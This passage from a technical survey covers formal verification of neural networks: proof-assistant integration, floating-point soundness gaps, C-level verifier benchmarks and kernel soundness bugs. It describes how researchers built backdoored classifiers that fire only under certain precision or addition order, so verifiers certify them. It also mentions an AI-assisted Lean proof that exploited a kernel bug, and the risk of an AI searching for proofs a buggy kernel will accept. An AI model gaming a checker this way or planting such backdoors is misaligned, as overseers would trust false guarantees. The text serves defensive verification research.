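$$|f(x) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25 \quad \text{whenever } |x_0|, |x_1| \le 3.25.$$

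Vehicle compiles one specification into queries for Marabou and definitions for a proof assistant. Marabou verifies the inequality, and a proof by induction extends the result to the car's behavior over unlimited time.

The proof assistant never receives the network. In Rocq and Imandra, Vehicle declares a function without a definition and adds the inequality as an axiom. In Isabelle, the inequality becomes an assumption of a named context (a locale), so it applies only within that context. In Agda, a macro calls Vehicle, which looks up the stored result and uses a hash to check that the network file has not changed.

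If Marabou's UNSAT result were wrong, the axiom would still not lead to a contradiction, because some functions satisfy it, such as $f(x) = x_1 - 2x_0$. Every theorem about the car would be correct for those functions but would not apply to the network in the car, and Rocq would not detect this.

The axiom also depends on Vehicle's translation. Daggitt and colleagues consider the risk of a mismatch low because the specification language is small. But one listing in their paper defines the Boolean version of "implies" as "or", presumably a slip in the text and not in the program. If the program did contain such an error, the proof assistant would still accept the resulting axiom.

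Replacing the axiom with a theorem would require a concrete definition of the network in the proof assistant, a certificate, a checker proved sound in the proof assistant, and a proof that the checked query expresses the property of that network. An Isabelle user could then instantiate the locale with the real network, and the locale's theorems would hold without the assumption. Imandra already has a checker proved sound, and Daggitt and colleagues hope to import Marabou's certificates into Imandra.

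They consider realistic networks impractical to represent in a proof assistant. PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, and earlier formalisations supported three. However, their dosing network uses ReLUs and has only about 9,000 weights and constants, so it might be a feasible first case.

### Networks that detect how they are run

Both routes are vulnerable in how they model numbers, as Murray's counterexamples to the Dafny certifier showed. Szász and colleagues exploited this weakness with networks whose behaviour depends on how the machine calculates.

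Their simplest device is a neuron that computes $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$. The result is 1 in exact arithmetic and in 64-bit floating point, but rounding makes it 0 in 32-bit. They built this neuron into a classifier of handwritten digits so that the classifier mislabels images when the neuron outputs 0. The classifier's accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit.

Other detectors respond to the order of addition. One adds 512 ones, then a very large number $\omega$, then $-\omega$. Added in that order, they sum to 512. If the machine starts with $\omega$, rounding removes each 1 as it is added, and the sum is 0. Parallel hardware often changes the order, and ONNX does not specify one.

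Szász and colleagues ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, combining two software libraries, CPUs and GPUs, and two batch sizes. They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on all the networks.

| Detector | Exact value | Triggered by | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 32-bit runs | 10 of 10 |
| Order1 | 15 | any value except 0 | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
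| Order2 | 2 | 0 | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order3 | 512 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

(For the one verifier that ran in 32-bit arithmetic, they reversed the precision trigger so that it responded to 64-bit runs.)

A correct proof doesn't help against the Order2 backdoor, because in exact arithmetic the Order2 neuron always returns 2. The backdoor therefore never opens, and the network is robust wherever the original classifier was. A solver could write a valid certificate for this, and the Imandra checker would be right to accept it. A formally verified verifier would also be right to answer UNSAT. The correctness theorems for both tools are about the real-number network, but the user runs a different function. Four configurations did detect Order2, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, since some verifiers compute intervals wide enough to include 0, which an exact checker would not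 do.

Szász and colleagues also prove, more generally, that interval bounds are sound for a deployed network if the verifier follows the network's precision, rounding and order of operations. They show that if the machine may use any order, then for some inputs, at least one order in the verifier gives bounds that exclude a possible output. They expect that a practical verifier will have to assume a great deal about the machine, preferably that its order of operations is fixed.

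A cruder remedy is to allow for the worst possible rounding error, as Murray's corrected test does. The standard error bound for a sum holds for any order of addition. For the Order3 neuron in 32-bit arithmetic, the bound is about 1,030, so the neuron's possible values include 0. A certifier that used this bound would not certify the network.

The machine must still follow the assumed arithmetic. According to Cordeiro and colleagues, some systems choose between several convolution algorithms at run time, or merge layers for speed. *TAO* (2025) proposes checking finished runs instead. Its protocol compares results, allowing a tolerance for each type of operation, and can trace a disputed result to a single operation.

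### Verifying the C code instead

Another way to close the gap is to verify the program that runs. C code fixes the number types and normally the order of operations, so a proof about it would cover rounding. Rounding matters even for simple functions. SoftSign, $x/(|x| + 1)$, never decreases over the real numbers, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at $x = 15$ to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger $x$. A lemma that SoftSign preserves order is therefore false for the code.

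*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tests this approach with NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 C programs, about half of them safe. They range from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. For many of the small functions, the developers established the right answer by trying every 32-bit input. Eight general-purpose software verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per program.

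Only 11% of the verdicts were correct. CBMC gave the most correct verdicts, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts and no wrong ones. Of the 225 wrong verdicts from all eight tools, 215 were false alarms, which waste time but don't certify an unsafe program. The other ten were false "safe" verdicts from PeSCo.

Size was the main limit. On average, the tools correctly solved 42% of the programs with a single layer, but less than 10% in every category of whole networks. In the two categories taken from the neural network competition, they solved 3% and 0%, although those networks have only 64 to 512 neurons.

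The software verifiers' answers also need supporting evidence. The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts on these programs because of a bug in its induction method, which its developers found only after the first version of the benchmark appeared. The 2025 version solved 231 programs correctly but made ten errors, and the 2026 version made none but solved only 114.

Exporting a network to C can also change the answer. The benchmark's developers dropped two of 208 unsafe competition queries because the known counterexamples no longer worked in the C version. The C code also leaves some rounding unspecified, because functions such as $e^x$ come from a mathematical library, and libraries round differently. When the developers supplied the source code of one library, nearly all the wrong verdicts from CBMC and Pinaka on programs that used these functions disappeared.

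### Bugs in proof assistants and compilers

Lean, like Isabelle, relies on a kernel to check every proof. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) explains that a soundness bug in the kernel can let a user prove "False", and therefore any statement. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The proof exploited a soundness bug in which the kernel failed to check one part of a definition, according to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the proof, but because of an unrelated bug.

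Lean's developers fixed the kernel within days. Lean's September release notes (2026) report three kernel soundness bugs found by AI adversarial testing. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, notes that people have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

Someone writing a proof about a neural network checker in good faith is unlikely to rely on such a bug by accident. The Collatz bug could be triggered only by sending a definition straight to the kernel, without Lean's usual checks. The risk is greater when an AI system writes the proof and searches for anything the kernel will accept.

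Lean now comes with con-leche, a kernel that Claude wrote and proved consistent under human supervision (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). It checks Lean's whole mathematical library in about 100 seconds. The proof does not cover the compiler or runtime, so the developers also made a version in Rust, reasoning that the two versions are unlikely to share a compiler bug.

That concern is justified. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean appeared to accept because of a bug in a low-level function for cutting strings, not a flaw in the kernel's logic.

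Neural network checkers are slow to evaluate in a kernel, and running them as compiled code means trusting the compiler too. Lean's *native_decide* command runs compiled code and accepts the result as a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) points out that known bugs in compiled code have led to proofs of "False". Desmartin and colleagues translate their Imandra checker to OCaml for speed, so they rely on the OCaml compiler. The SAT checker cake_lpr avoids this dependence by using a verified compiler, but no neural network checker seems to do so.

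### Is a shorter program easier to trust?

Marabou's leaf check multiplies a vector by a matrix, adds up some bounds and tests a sign. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for a similar check grows linearly with the number of non-zero entries and the length of the fractions. A person can read and understand a few hundred lines of such code in an afternoon, but no one could do that with the whole of α,β-CROWN.

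However, short code can depend on much longer code, and it can still be wrong. The 800-line APTP checker depends on the much larger Gurobi, and the mishandled tie that Tobler and colleagues found was in a single comparison.

To trust a proved program, a reader can skip the code and the proof but has to read the theorem and every definition and axiom it uses. For the Dafny certifier, these include the definitions of a network, a distance and robustness, and some textbook facts about norms. IsaSAT has 200,000 lines of proof, but a user mainly needs to read the short statement of what its answers mean.

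The user must also trust the proof assistant. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* (2026) puts Lean's kernel at about 5,000 lines of C++, so replacing a 500-line checker with a formally verified one can increase the amount of trusted code. The replacement is usually still worthwhile, because many other projects use the same kernel and people search it for bugs, whereas a new checker may have had only two or three readers.

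The rest of the trusted base can be much larger than either. Vehicle's links to training and verification tools take up 60,000 lines of Haskell, three times the length of α,β-CROWN's own code. Not all of those lines can affect soundness, but a user who relies on Vehicle gains little from shortening a 500-line checker.
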